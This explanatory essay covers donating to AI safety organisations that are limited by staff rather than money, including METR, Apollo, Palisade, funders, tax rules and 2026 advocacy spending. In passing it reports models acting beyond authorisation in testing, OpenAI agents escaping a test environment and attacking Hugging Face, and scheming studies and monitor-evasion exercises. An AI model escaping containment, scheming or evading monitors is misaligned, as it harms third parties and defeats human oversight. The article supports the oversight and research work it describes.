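# Giving to AI safety organisations that are short of staff rather than money

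## What these organisations do and how staff can run short before money

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through people losing control of the systems they build. Much of this work happens inside the companies that develop AI. A smaller part happens at independent organisations, many of them charities, whose staff test the companies' models, investigate incidents and develop methods for controlling AI systems. Philanthropy funds a large share of the independent work, and individuals can usually donate too.

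Money is no longer the main shortage at some of these organisations. Beth Barnes, chief executive of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money, having raised substantial funds but been unable to hire enough researchers. METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard, which relays the interview. Barnes's statement deserves some weight because a chief executive who wants donations has little reason to play down the need for them, though it also serves as recruitment advertising. It raises the question of what a donation achieves when an organisation cannot find enough people to spend it on.

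### The organisations

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is based in Berkeley, California. Its staff measure what the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) can do. More recently, they have also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would detect them. METR is best known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, and Business Standard gives a figure of around 35. By late November, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy teams.

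Apollo Research began in London and concentrates on scheming, its word for AI systems covertly pursuing goals their developers did not want. It tests models for the large AI companies, studies how scheming arises, advises governments and sells a tool for monitoring AI agents that write code. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the nonprofit that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. Investors pay for the product arm, while philanthropy still supports the governance work and some of the research. Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office in May 2026 and wanted ten or more there by the end of the year, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

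Redwood Research, a nonprofit, introduced AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to subvert its overseers. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* also describes consulting for governments and for companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. FAR.AI, another nonprofit in Berkeley, does technical research on making AI systems robust and runs workshops for other researchers in the field.

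Palisade Research, also in Berkeley, studies how the newest models behave and explains the results to policymakers and the public. Its operating budget was much smaller, at around $1.5 million in 2024 according to Impala's *Palisade Research*, a charity profile. Its funding position also contrasts with METR's. In December 2025 it had about seven months of runway, the time an organisation could keep operating on the money it holds, and it was raising money to hire two to four research engineers and two or three people for science communication. So "AI safety is short of people, not money" is false of the field as a whole, though it may be true of some organisations.

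### Where their money comes from

A few large funders matter a great deal. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Talos, for example, which places fellows in European policy organisations, has historically received most of its budget from Coefficient Giving via Good Ventures. It reports that some government bodies and think tanks hesitate to take staff funded by a single American donor.

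The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants from the wealth of a few donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It sometimes matches other people's gifts, as when it promised to double donations to Palisade up to $1,133,000. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds, in which many donors combine their money and Longview's staff choose the recipients. These funders are also short of people, since somebody has to find and assess each grant.

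METR has many kinds of funder. Its list of supporters includes The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations, pooled funds from Longview and the German group Effektiv Spenden, recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small further part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

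### Why the work outran the staff in 2026

AI companies released models quickly in 2026, and several models did things in testing that their developers had not authorised. Both created work for outside evaluators such as METR. METR's *Updates* lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and early November, two evaluations of models before their release, and two exercises in which staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In May METR also published a risk report that drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

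Each of these jobs takes up large blocks of skilled people's time. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data, including interview notes, to review the company's claims about how far AI was speeding up its research. Other jobs arrive without warning. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents joined the attack. Two people from METR and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the outside investigation, which took them away from the work they had planned for August.

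Similarly, Apollo Research described quickly growing market demand for its evaluations in January. It also advertised a job that would involve an evaluation campaign every couple of weeks. Demand also shifted towards more laborious work. Evaluators who test only the finished model cannot see what happened earlier in its development, and in September Apollo argued that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. It proposed placing evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees.

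On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in certain areas, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is so far the only organisation at the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has promised something similar, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

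If all six people come from METR's technical staff, the placement takes about a quarter of that staff. Placing six evaluators at each of the six signatories would require 36 people, more than METR's whole technical staff, though nobody has proposed that METR do this alone.

Six people may be too few even for one company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators station permanently in large banks, but Krell replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Because the six can see everything an employee sees, they also face an employee's volume of documents, and he expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up. But in the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed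 the placement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

The two views are compatible. Krell argues from his experience of security audits, not measurement, but it is hard to dispute his point that a small team will leave things unread. Its findings can still matter. The 11-week review produced an estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Rodriguez reports that several researchers changed their expectations because of it. Such a finding from a small team makes a good case for a larger one, and Krell wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

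This list of finished work leaves out the projects that METR or Apollo turned down. It shows that people were busy, but the main evidence that good projects went undone is still what Barnes and her colleagues report. A lack of permission from companies can also limit evaluators' work. Before companies gave this much access, extra evaluators would have had less to examine.

### An example with 12 researchers

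Suppose a research group has 12 researchers and a list of 20 projects it considers worth doing. Each project occupies two researchers for a year, so six projects run and 14 wait. If a donor gives the group $300,000, it could buy more computing time, rent a nicer office, or leave the money in the bank. None of these would start a seventh project, because that needs two researchers and all 12 are busy.

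The researchers here are the *binding constraint*: the input whose shortage currently sets how much an organisation can do, so that more of any other input adds little. A broader term is *staff capacity*, the amount of work an organisation's present researchers, managers and operations staff can carry out well. It is broader because researchers can be plentiful while something else holds them up. Let each manager supervise at most four projects, and let each project need $150,000 of computing. The number of projects that can run is then the smallest of four numbers:

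projects = min(20, researchers ÷ 2, 4 × managers, computing budget ÷ $150,000)

With 12 researchers, two managers and a computing budget of $1.2 million, the four numbers are 20, 6, 8 and 8. The smallest is six, so the organisation can run six projects. The same gift can have quite different effects if one of the inputs changes.

| The group's situation | Use of the $300,000 | Projects before | Projects after |
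|---|---|---|---|
| 12 researchers, two managers, $1.2 million for computing | More computing | 6 | 6 |
| The same | One more researcher | 6 | 6, with one researcher spare |
| Only one manager | A second manager | 4 | 6 |
| Only $600,000 for computing | More computing | 4 | 6 |

Even when a gift does lead to hiring, staff are added as whole people, and one extra researcher can't start a project that needs two. The real cost of adding one person is similar in size to the gift in the example. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), from a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, sets out a $4.1 million budget for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff and a $5.1 million budget for 16.02. The extra million pays for about three people, or roughly $324,000 each. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, so the gift in the example would not cover one person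 there at the top of the scale.

Real groups are less rigid than the formula. More computing might let the six teams finish sooner, or a contractor might take over some of the engineering, so the definition uses "little" rather than "nothing" for what other inputs add.

*Marginal value* is the good done by the next dollar given, rather than the average good done per dollar so far. Say the group spends $6 million a year. With only one manager, it runs four projects at an average of $1.5 million each, and a $300,000 gift that pays for a second manager adds two more at $150,000 each. If the group is instead limited by a shortage of researchers, it runs six projects at an average of $1 million each, and the same gift adds none. A donor who judges by an organisation's record is looking at the average, which can make the next gift seem either less or more useful than it would be.

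*Room for more funding* is the amount an organisation could still receive and spend above a stated standard of usefulness. In the computing case, if the standard is one new project for every $150,000, the room is $300,000; after that, researchers run out. Organisations publish their own estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes and has a new AI strategy team, put its core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million without growth and thought it could productively use at least $9.3 million. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three primary workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. "Productively" and "excellent" are rough standards set by the organisations seeking the money, and a donor cannot tell from either figure which input the last million would buy.

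The terms of a gift also matter. An organisation may spend an *unrestricted gift* on anything within its purpose, but a *project gift* only on a named piece of work. If a donor gives the group $300,000 for its seventh project while all 12 researchers are busy, the group has to leave the money unspent, find new people, or take two researchers off other work. With an unrestricted gift, it could pay for the missing manager instead, if it knows that it lacks one.

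### Three meanings of "talent constraint"

When an organisation reports that talent limits it, it may be describing any of three situations, and money has a different effect in each.

An AI safety organisation may be unable to hire at any salary, because very few people could do the work or because those people have commitments they would not drop for money. More money for pay then won't help this year, although it might help train people who could do the work later.

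The group may be unable to hire because suitable people want more than it now pays. This is a shortage of money, but the amount needed can be much larger than it looks. Suppose the 12 researchers earn $250,000 each and the two people needed for a seventh project want $350,000 each. Their pay comes to $700,000. The group may also have to raise everyone else to $350,000 to keep them, which would add $1.2 million. The seventh project would then cost $1.9 million a year in salaries, so $300,000 would not be nearly enough.

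An organisation may also be short of staff because it is unwilling to lower its hiring standard. It could fill its vacancies next month at the salary it already offers, but expects that weaker researchers would take up more of their colleagues' time than they saved, or make mistakes that damaged its reputation. This judgement can be sound, particularly for an evaluator whose reports are useful only if readers trust them, but it can also be too cautious. Money might help indirectly by paying for managers who can bring less experienced people up to the standard.

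To learn which situation applies, a donor can ask how many offers the organisation made in the past year, how many candidates declined, and where they went instead. The donor can also ask whether a salary 50% higher would have changed those candidates' minds, and what would have happened if the organisation had hired the best applicant it rejected. Barnes's remark about talent is consistent with all three situations. METR did hire new staff in the spring of 2026, for which it thanked both keen candidates and generous donors, so "at any price" cannot be literally true there. METR's hiring managers would have to say whether the remaining posts stay empty because of pay or because of the hiring standard.

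## The case for giving to work that is short of money instead

If an organisation lacks the people to turn another dollar into work, a donor can look for one that has them. In 2026 some donors and campaigners began to argue that AI safety money should move from research into political advocacy, meaning attempts to change what governments do by lobbying legislators, campaigning in public or helping candidates win elections. Their argument has four premises:

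1. Charities that do AI safety research already receive tens of millions of dollars, and people limit them more than money does.
2. Political advocacy for AI safety receives very little, and money does limit it.
3. The law keeps large foundations out of much of this advocacy, and concern for their reputations keeps them out of much of the rest.
4. Companies can ignore safety research until a law obliges them to use it, so advocacy matters at least as much as research.

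An individual faces neither the legal limits nor, usually, the reputational ones. Supporters conclude that an individual's dollar does more in advocacy.

For the first premise, they cite FAR.AI, which secured over $30 million in 2025, and MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, with nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. For the second, they cite the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they call the largest AI safety group of its legal type. It spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million. They also cite the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain foreign countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

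Before these figures came out, *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) had described policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research.

### What each kind of nonprofit may do

Most of these organisations fall into one of two classes under US tax law. Gifts to a 501(c)(3), the ordinary charity, are tax-deductible, but the charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office and may lobby only to a limited extent. Gifts to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, are not deductible, but it may lobby without limit and may take part in elections as long as that is not its primary activity.

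"Limited" lobbying can still be a fair amount. A charity that opts for the tax code's numerical test may spend 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, with a total limit of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $1.5 million, about what Palisade had in 2024, could therefore spend $225,000. One with a budget of $3.2 million could match the Action Fund's $310,000.

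The rules for foundations are stricter. A private foundation pays a penalty tax on money it earmarks for lobbying. It can give to a 501(c)(4) for non-partisan charitable work, but it must monitor and document how the recipient spends the grant, which many foundations prefer to avoid. Most donor-advised funds (accounts whose donors take the tax deduction first and recommend gifts to charity later) and employers' matching programmes also exclude 501(c)(4)s.

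Individuals can also give up to $7,000 directly to each candidate across a primary and a general election. Because this cap limits what any one donor can give, the number of donors matters. Super PACs, political committees that campaign independently of the candidates, can take unlimited sums. Only US citizens and permanent residents can give by either route, and their names usually become public.

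### What giving up the deduction costs

Since 2026, a donor can deduct only the part of their yearly charitable giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and the deduction saves at most 35 cents per dollar. If *t* is the donor's rate of tax relief, a gift above the floor costs the donor

cost = gift − *t* × (gift − 0.005 × income)

A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity can deduct $975,000, the amount above the $25,000 floor. This saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. Supporters of the argument suggest giving that amount to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group instead, which leaves the donor no worse off. The advocacy group gets less than the charity would have, so each dollar it receives has to do about 1.5 times as much good for the switch to break even.

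| Income | Gift to a 501(c)(3) | Tax relief rate | Tax saved | Real cost | Break-even value of a 501(c)(4) dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | 35% | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 |
| $150,000 | $10,000 | 24% | $2,220 | $7,780 | 1.29 |
| $3 million | $15,000 | 35% | $0 | $15,000 | 1.00 |

The donor in the last row gives exactly 0.5% of income, so nothing is deductible and there is no tax reason to choose a charity. These figures assume the donor itemises deductions and makes no other charitable gifts that year. If other gifts have already reached the 0.5% floor, the $1 million gift costs $650,000. State income tax can raise the break-even value further, and gifts of shares need a separate calculation because of capital gains tax.

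For most donors, then, the deduction should settle the choice only if research and advocacy are close in value.

### Whether research is rich and advocacy poor

FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), confirms the first figure, though it describes commitments rather than cash received. FAR.AI plans to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and train over 20 fellows annually, so it evidently thought it could use money to hire more staff. The size of the total doesn't show how much good an additional donation would do. METR's statement that it is limited by talent is better evidence for the first premise, but it concerns one organisation, and Palisade's short runway is evidence against the premise.

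The tax categories also don't describe Palisade well, because it is a 501(c)(3) but much of its work is advocacy in the broad sense. Critics of the argument cite Palisade and PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, as charities that do advocacy and are short of money. They think the distinction that matters is between research and advocacy. They say most large funders dislike advocacy about extreme AI risks whatever the recipient's tax status, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of a few exceptions.

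Supporters have largely accepted this, but reply that a donor can still use an organisation's tax status to work out who else can give to it. Legally, that seems right. A foundation is free to fund Palisade if it likes the work, but may have to turn down a lobbying group it likes. But a donor who used tax status as a filter would miss the advocacy charities, because gifts to them are also deductible.

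The evidence that Coefficient Giving neglects policy is weaker than it looks. Supporters counted three policy grants among 158 that its AI fund made in 2025. They found these by searching for the word "policy", which missed several policy grants of over $1 million, including ones to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The list was also incomplete. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of funders from mid-2026, counts 226 grants across two of Coefficient Giving's funds. However, the missing policy grants went to 501(c)(3)s, so they refute the claim that Coefficient Giving neglects policy but not the claim that it neglects lobbying.

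Coefficient Giving can legally fund 501(c)(4)s, and gave $3 million to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in August 2024. Its caution comes from concern about its reputation. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that Coefficient Giving had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. But a funder's concerns can change faster than the law, and by the summer of 2026 Coefficient Giving was hiring for US AI policy roles in Washington, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. Not every large funder is as wary. Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

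A little evidence suggests that more people would work in advocacy if there were money to hire them. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts reported finding only one or two suitable AI safety openings in the previous six to twelve months. Another participant in the same discussion suspected the opposite, that funders hold back because the field lacks excellent policy people. One job search can't settle this, and the lobbyist was looking in the UK, while most of the argument is about Washington.

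Even when an advocacy group wants money, a particular donor may not be able to give it any. ControlAI, for example, campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI and has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries. It accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so someone with $5,000 to give cannot donate to it.

### Advocacy money by late 2026

The argument predates most of the spending on the November 2026 midterm elections, and that spending changes the second premise a good deal.

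Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation, launched in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, followed within months. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. That total includes spending by Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, whose super PAC and 501(c)(4) together raised $11.7 million.

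The safety side spent more than its opponents. Groups that want stronger safeguards spent $39 million and Leading the Future spent about $34 million, according to CNBC's count of federal filings up to 20 October, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. After the election, Public First put its own spending at over $63 million, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These later totals also include some state contests. Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments, so it could have spent far more, but Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees.

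In lobbying, however, big AI companies far outspend the Action Fund. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI declared $5.79 million of federal lobbying for July to September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier; the companies use different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta's spending and the three companies' declared total are each nearly 20 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

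Still, comparing $310,000 with $100 million makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it sets one group against an entire industry. The industry's lobbying also covers much besides AI safety. Apple, for example, spent part of its record $3.1 million on tariffs and age checks in app stores, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. And some companies lobby for regulation at least some of the time. But even if only half of the $100 million was spent opposing safety rules, and all safety groups together spent ten times what the Action Fund did, the ratio would still be 16 to 1.

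So the claimed gap has closed in congressional elections and very probably remains in lobbying, though it may be narrowing there. Anthropic gave $20 million, about 65 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025, to the nonprofit associated with Public First. Anthropic required that none of it go on elections, which leaves lobbying and public campaigning. But the resulting laws would regulate Anthropic, and a group that wants to criticise Anthropic as freely as OpenAI will need other donors. An individual's gift to an independent lobbying group may be worth more for that reason, though it is hard to say how much more.

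### What the money achieves

Even a very large gap in spending is not enough to tell how much the next dollar would help. Suppose the industry spends $100 million opposing a bill. Economists often model such contests by setting each side's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. In another version, they square both sums first, which makes a heavily outspent side much less likely to win. The table shows how many percentage points another $1 million would add to the safety side's chance of winning.

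| Assumption | Safety side goes from $1 million to $2 million | Safety side goes from $100 million to $101 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance equals share of spending | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Chance equals share of squared spending | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Under the first assumption, the extra million is about four times as valuable as it would be without the gap. Under the second, it is about a seventeenth as valuable, because industry lobbying overwhelms the work the donor funds. Both formulas are crude, since legislators respond to voters and to argument as well as to money. But someone who cites the gap as a reason to give is relying on something like the first.

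The midterms offer some mixed evidence on election spending. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was running. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost 39% to 35%, though he might have lost by more without the help. The race also prompted the protests that cost Leading the Future its $25 million.

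Smaller sums sometimes coincided with better results. Guardrails Alliance spent just over $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The group also spent $300,000 supporting the woman who unseated one of them.

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed. These rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Even a winning candidate may not agree with the group that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

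Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this area, has estimated that giving to politicians and PACs does roughly five times as much good as giving to the best 501(c)(4)s. If he is right, the tax deduction hardly matters. The midterm results can't confirm or refute his estimate, because nobody knows how those races would have gone without the money. He also made the estimate before tens of millions of dollars arrived during 2026, and an extra $7,000 presumably has less effect in a race where outside groups have already spent $23 million than in one they have ignored.

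Safety groups also have the harder task in Congress. A bill must usually pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president, while opponents need to block it at only one of these steps. Matching the industry's spending would therefore not give safety groups an even chance. However, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do more harm than good, and a legislator may fear those voters more than a super PAC.

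Advocacy can also do harm. Some Democrats warn that Guardrails Alliance's campaigns against members of their party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI, Curi reports, and allies of President Trump have begun attacking safety advocates by name. If AI safety became one party's cause, it would be harder to find 60 votes in the Senate. A research gift that sits in the bank for a year does no harm. That is a reason to choose an advocacy group more carefully than a research group, and perhaps to prefer one that works with both parties.

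The fourth premise, that research matters little until a law enforces it, is only partly right. Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-level access without a law requiring it, although a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily. Lawmakers also need research to decide what companies should test for and how anyone would check. If advocacy succeeded and Congress required outside evaluation of every leading AI company, the organisations that now struggle to hire would immediately need many more evaluators, and the staff shortage would get worse, at least for a while.

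## The case for paying to expand an organisation's capacity

On another view, a staff shortage is partly a shortage of money, so a donor who wants to support research need not turn to advocacy when an organisation lacks staff. Money can't quickly produce an experienced researcher, but it can help an organisation find researchers, persuade them to join and make good use of them. Barnes has described growing the team as METR's central constraint, while adding that fundraising constrains recruiting "to some degree" because AI companies pay so much.

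Some of the things a donor could pay for would help much sooner than others. Several also require hiring someone who may be as hard to find as a researcher.

### Salaries and recruiters

Higher pay helps when suitable people want more than the organisation offers. An organisation can raise an offer in a day, though the new hire may need a few months to leave another job. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a pay range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberforensics job that METR posted around the start of September.

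Offering higher salaries stops working if AI companies raise theirs too. METR already aims to match the companies' pay, so a gift towards its salaries might change little. A smaller organisation that keeps losing candidates over pay would gain more.

A recruiter helps when good people would join but researchers lack the time to look for them. METR's hiring process can include a coding screen, take-home tests, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. Suppose a search for one researcher takes up the following amounts of existing researchers' time:

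| Step | Candidates | Staff hours per candidate | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking take-home tests | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Interviews, including notes | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Two-day trial | 3 | 16 | 48 |

In this invented example, one search takes 98 hours. If half of all searches end without a hire, each hire takes nearly 200 hours, or about five working weeks.

A recruiter can't take over most of this work, because marking a technical test or hosting a trial needs a researcher's judgement. The larger saving comes from finding better candidates at the start. If every search succeeded, the cost per hire would fall by half. A new recruiter would probably need some months to learn what the organisation wants before finding better candidates.

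Sorting through more applications may not help much. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring in the field, reports that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. The evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, a recruiter should spend more time approaching people who haven't applied.

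### Operations staff

Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment, offices and computer systems. Without them, researchers do this work themselves or it doesn't get done. According to the review, a vacant head of operations post can block an organisation's growth, and filling it might allow the organisation to hire several more researchers. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career guide, describes a chief operating officer as someone who "multiplies the output of the entire organisation".

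It is plausible that empty operations posts hold back research hiring, since a group can't add six people if nobody can run the searches, arrange visas and set up payroll. But the review relies on interviews and unpublished data on this point, and its author had been in the field for only four months. Nobody has counted how many research hires empty operations posts have blocked.

Money may not fill the post quickly. Organisations want someone who has run a growing organisation before and also cares about AI safety, but the review finds that most available candidates are "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". Experienced people who want to move into the field also find it difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described it as the most complicated career change they had made.

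Some operations work, such as finance and legal work, is much easier to buy because it often requires no background in AI safety. Even small organisations usually give payroll and taxes to specialists or outside consultants. A donor could pay for this help immediately, which would free existing operations staff for work that requires knowledge of the field. Better pay might also draw more people into operations, since technical posts typically pay more, according to the review.

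Operations staff also protect what an organisation already has. In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an attacker had stolen a key to publicly available AI models in March. A researcher had left the key on a personal cloud server, where a bug in an AI-written app had silently disabled its login check. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server for the key and then spent about $600,000 of credits over three weeks.

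METR gives several reasons why it was slow to notice the theft. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and spurious error messages, and its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit usage limits. The model's developer had given METR the credits free, so it got no bill that might have alerted it and had no way to cap the spending. METR doesn't attribute the theft or the delay to a shortage of operations staff.

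METR's response did include more staff. It hired a security lead, planned to hire a full-time security engineer and bought more help from its outside security consultant. It also began reviewing the security of any app that a researcher wants to make public. Operations and security staff do this kind of work, which researchers rarely have time for.

METR could not have spent the $600,000 on salaries. A leak of confidential material could do it far more harm, because companies might stop giving it access. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some output from sensitive models, and an independent researcher reported the flaw. METR found no evidence that attackers had read anything sensitive in either incident. During the May attacks, however, it turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data, which shows that a security problem can take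 up research time even when nothing leaks.

### Research managers

A research manager supervises researchers and keeps projects moving, but doesn't necessarily lead the science. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". The work takes both management experience and some familiarity with the research, and people who care about AI safety mostly want to do research themselves.

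This shortage may be easier to relieve than a shortage of researchers, since 80,000 Hours thinks project managers and executive coaches from other fields can do the job well. Hiring from outside also avoids losing a researcher to management. In the earlier example, a group with 12 researchers and one manager can run four projects. If it promotes a researcher, it has two managers but only 11 researchers, enough for five projects. If it hires a manager from outside, it keeps all 12 researchers and can run six.

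A gift that pays for a new research manager might take six months to affect an organisation's research. MATS advertised for one with two to five years' relevant experience (*Research Manager*, 2026). Applications closed on 20 October for a January 2027 start, at least ten weeks later. The organisation also needs time to write the advertisement and train the manager.

A manager adds little to a very small organisation. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, an earlier report based on 31 interviews, found that organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted people to run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 staff prioritised managers and strong communicators. A donor can ask how many people each manager supervises and whether projects have stalled for lack of supervision.

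### Contractors and borrowed staff

Contractors can start sooner than employees and don't have to be promised years of work. They suit tasks with clear limits, such as building a website or maintaining the software that runs evaluations. One contributor to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) was exploring a service to connect AI safety organisations with freelancers, having heard that the wider effective altruism movement underuses them.

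A contract can also lead to a permanent job. In spring 2026, METR hired some of its strongest infrastructure contractors full-time. An employer learns more from months of real work than from a two-day trial, and both sides can part without much harm if the contract goes badly.

A secondment, in which one organisation lends staff to another, is useful in an emergency but doesn't increase the total number of researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Redwood's chief scientist joined the six-day Hugging Face investigation on a contract with METR. This gave METR a third investigator without a long search, but took time away from Redwood's own work. Borrowing from a university or a security firm would bring in someone new to the field, though that person would have more to learn.

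Outside staff are hardest to use where the work is confidential. A company that lets six named METR employees see its internal documents might not let a freelancer see them. After the March theft, METR also tightened its rules on employees and contractors putting its data or keys on outside devices.

### Computing and runway

Money buys computing power within days. More of it helps if researchers are waiting for experiments to finish or avoiding larger ones because of the cost, but it does little if they don't know what to try next. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power across all their winning entries.

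The contest uses a small model, so other research may need much more computing power. But AI companies already let METR use their models for free, so a donor who pays for such use may be buying something a company would have provided anyway. Renting processors for experiments on openly available models carries less of that risk.

A short runway makes hiring harder because people are reluctant to leave a secure job for one that may end in a few months. Palisade, for instance, was trying to hire with only about seven months of runway. Hiring also shortens the runway. An organisation that spends $1.5 million a year and holds $875,000 has seven months of runway. If it hires two people at a full annual cost of $300,000 each, its spending rises to $2.1 million a year and its money lasts only five months.

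To offer the two recruits 18 months of security, the organisation would need $3.15 million in the bank, which is $2.275 million more than it has. Only $900,000 of the $3.15 million would pay for the recruits. The rest would pay for everyone else, since a job isn't secure if the organisation closes.

A gift that extends an organisation's runway can help it hire even while most of the money stays in the bank. The gift takes effect as soon as candidates can rely on it, so a firm written commitment may work nearly as well as cash. But once the runway is long enough to reassure candidates, extending it further won't attract more of them. METR, with around $71 million in recent commitments, has probably reached that point.

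### AI agents as substitutes for staff

If AI agents can do research, donors might be able to pay for them in place of the missing staff. Redwood Research estimates that the best models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length that they complete successfully half the time, so a donor could buy a lot of work.

An organisation short of staff also has to count the time spent checking. Say that an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts and that a researcher needs *c* hours to check each one. An average success then takes 1/*p* attempts, so

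staff time per finished task = *c* ÷ *p*

If half the attempts succeed, each finished task needs two checks on average. For a task that takes a researcher ten hours, the agent therefore saves staff time only if a check takes less than five hours. This assumes that checks catch every failure and that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. Both assumptions favour the agent.

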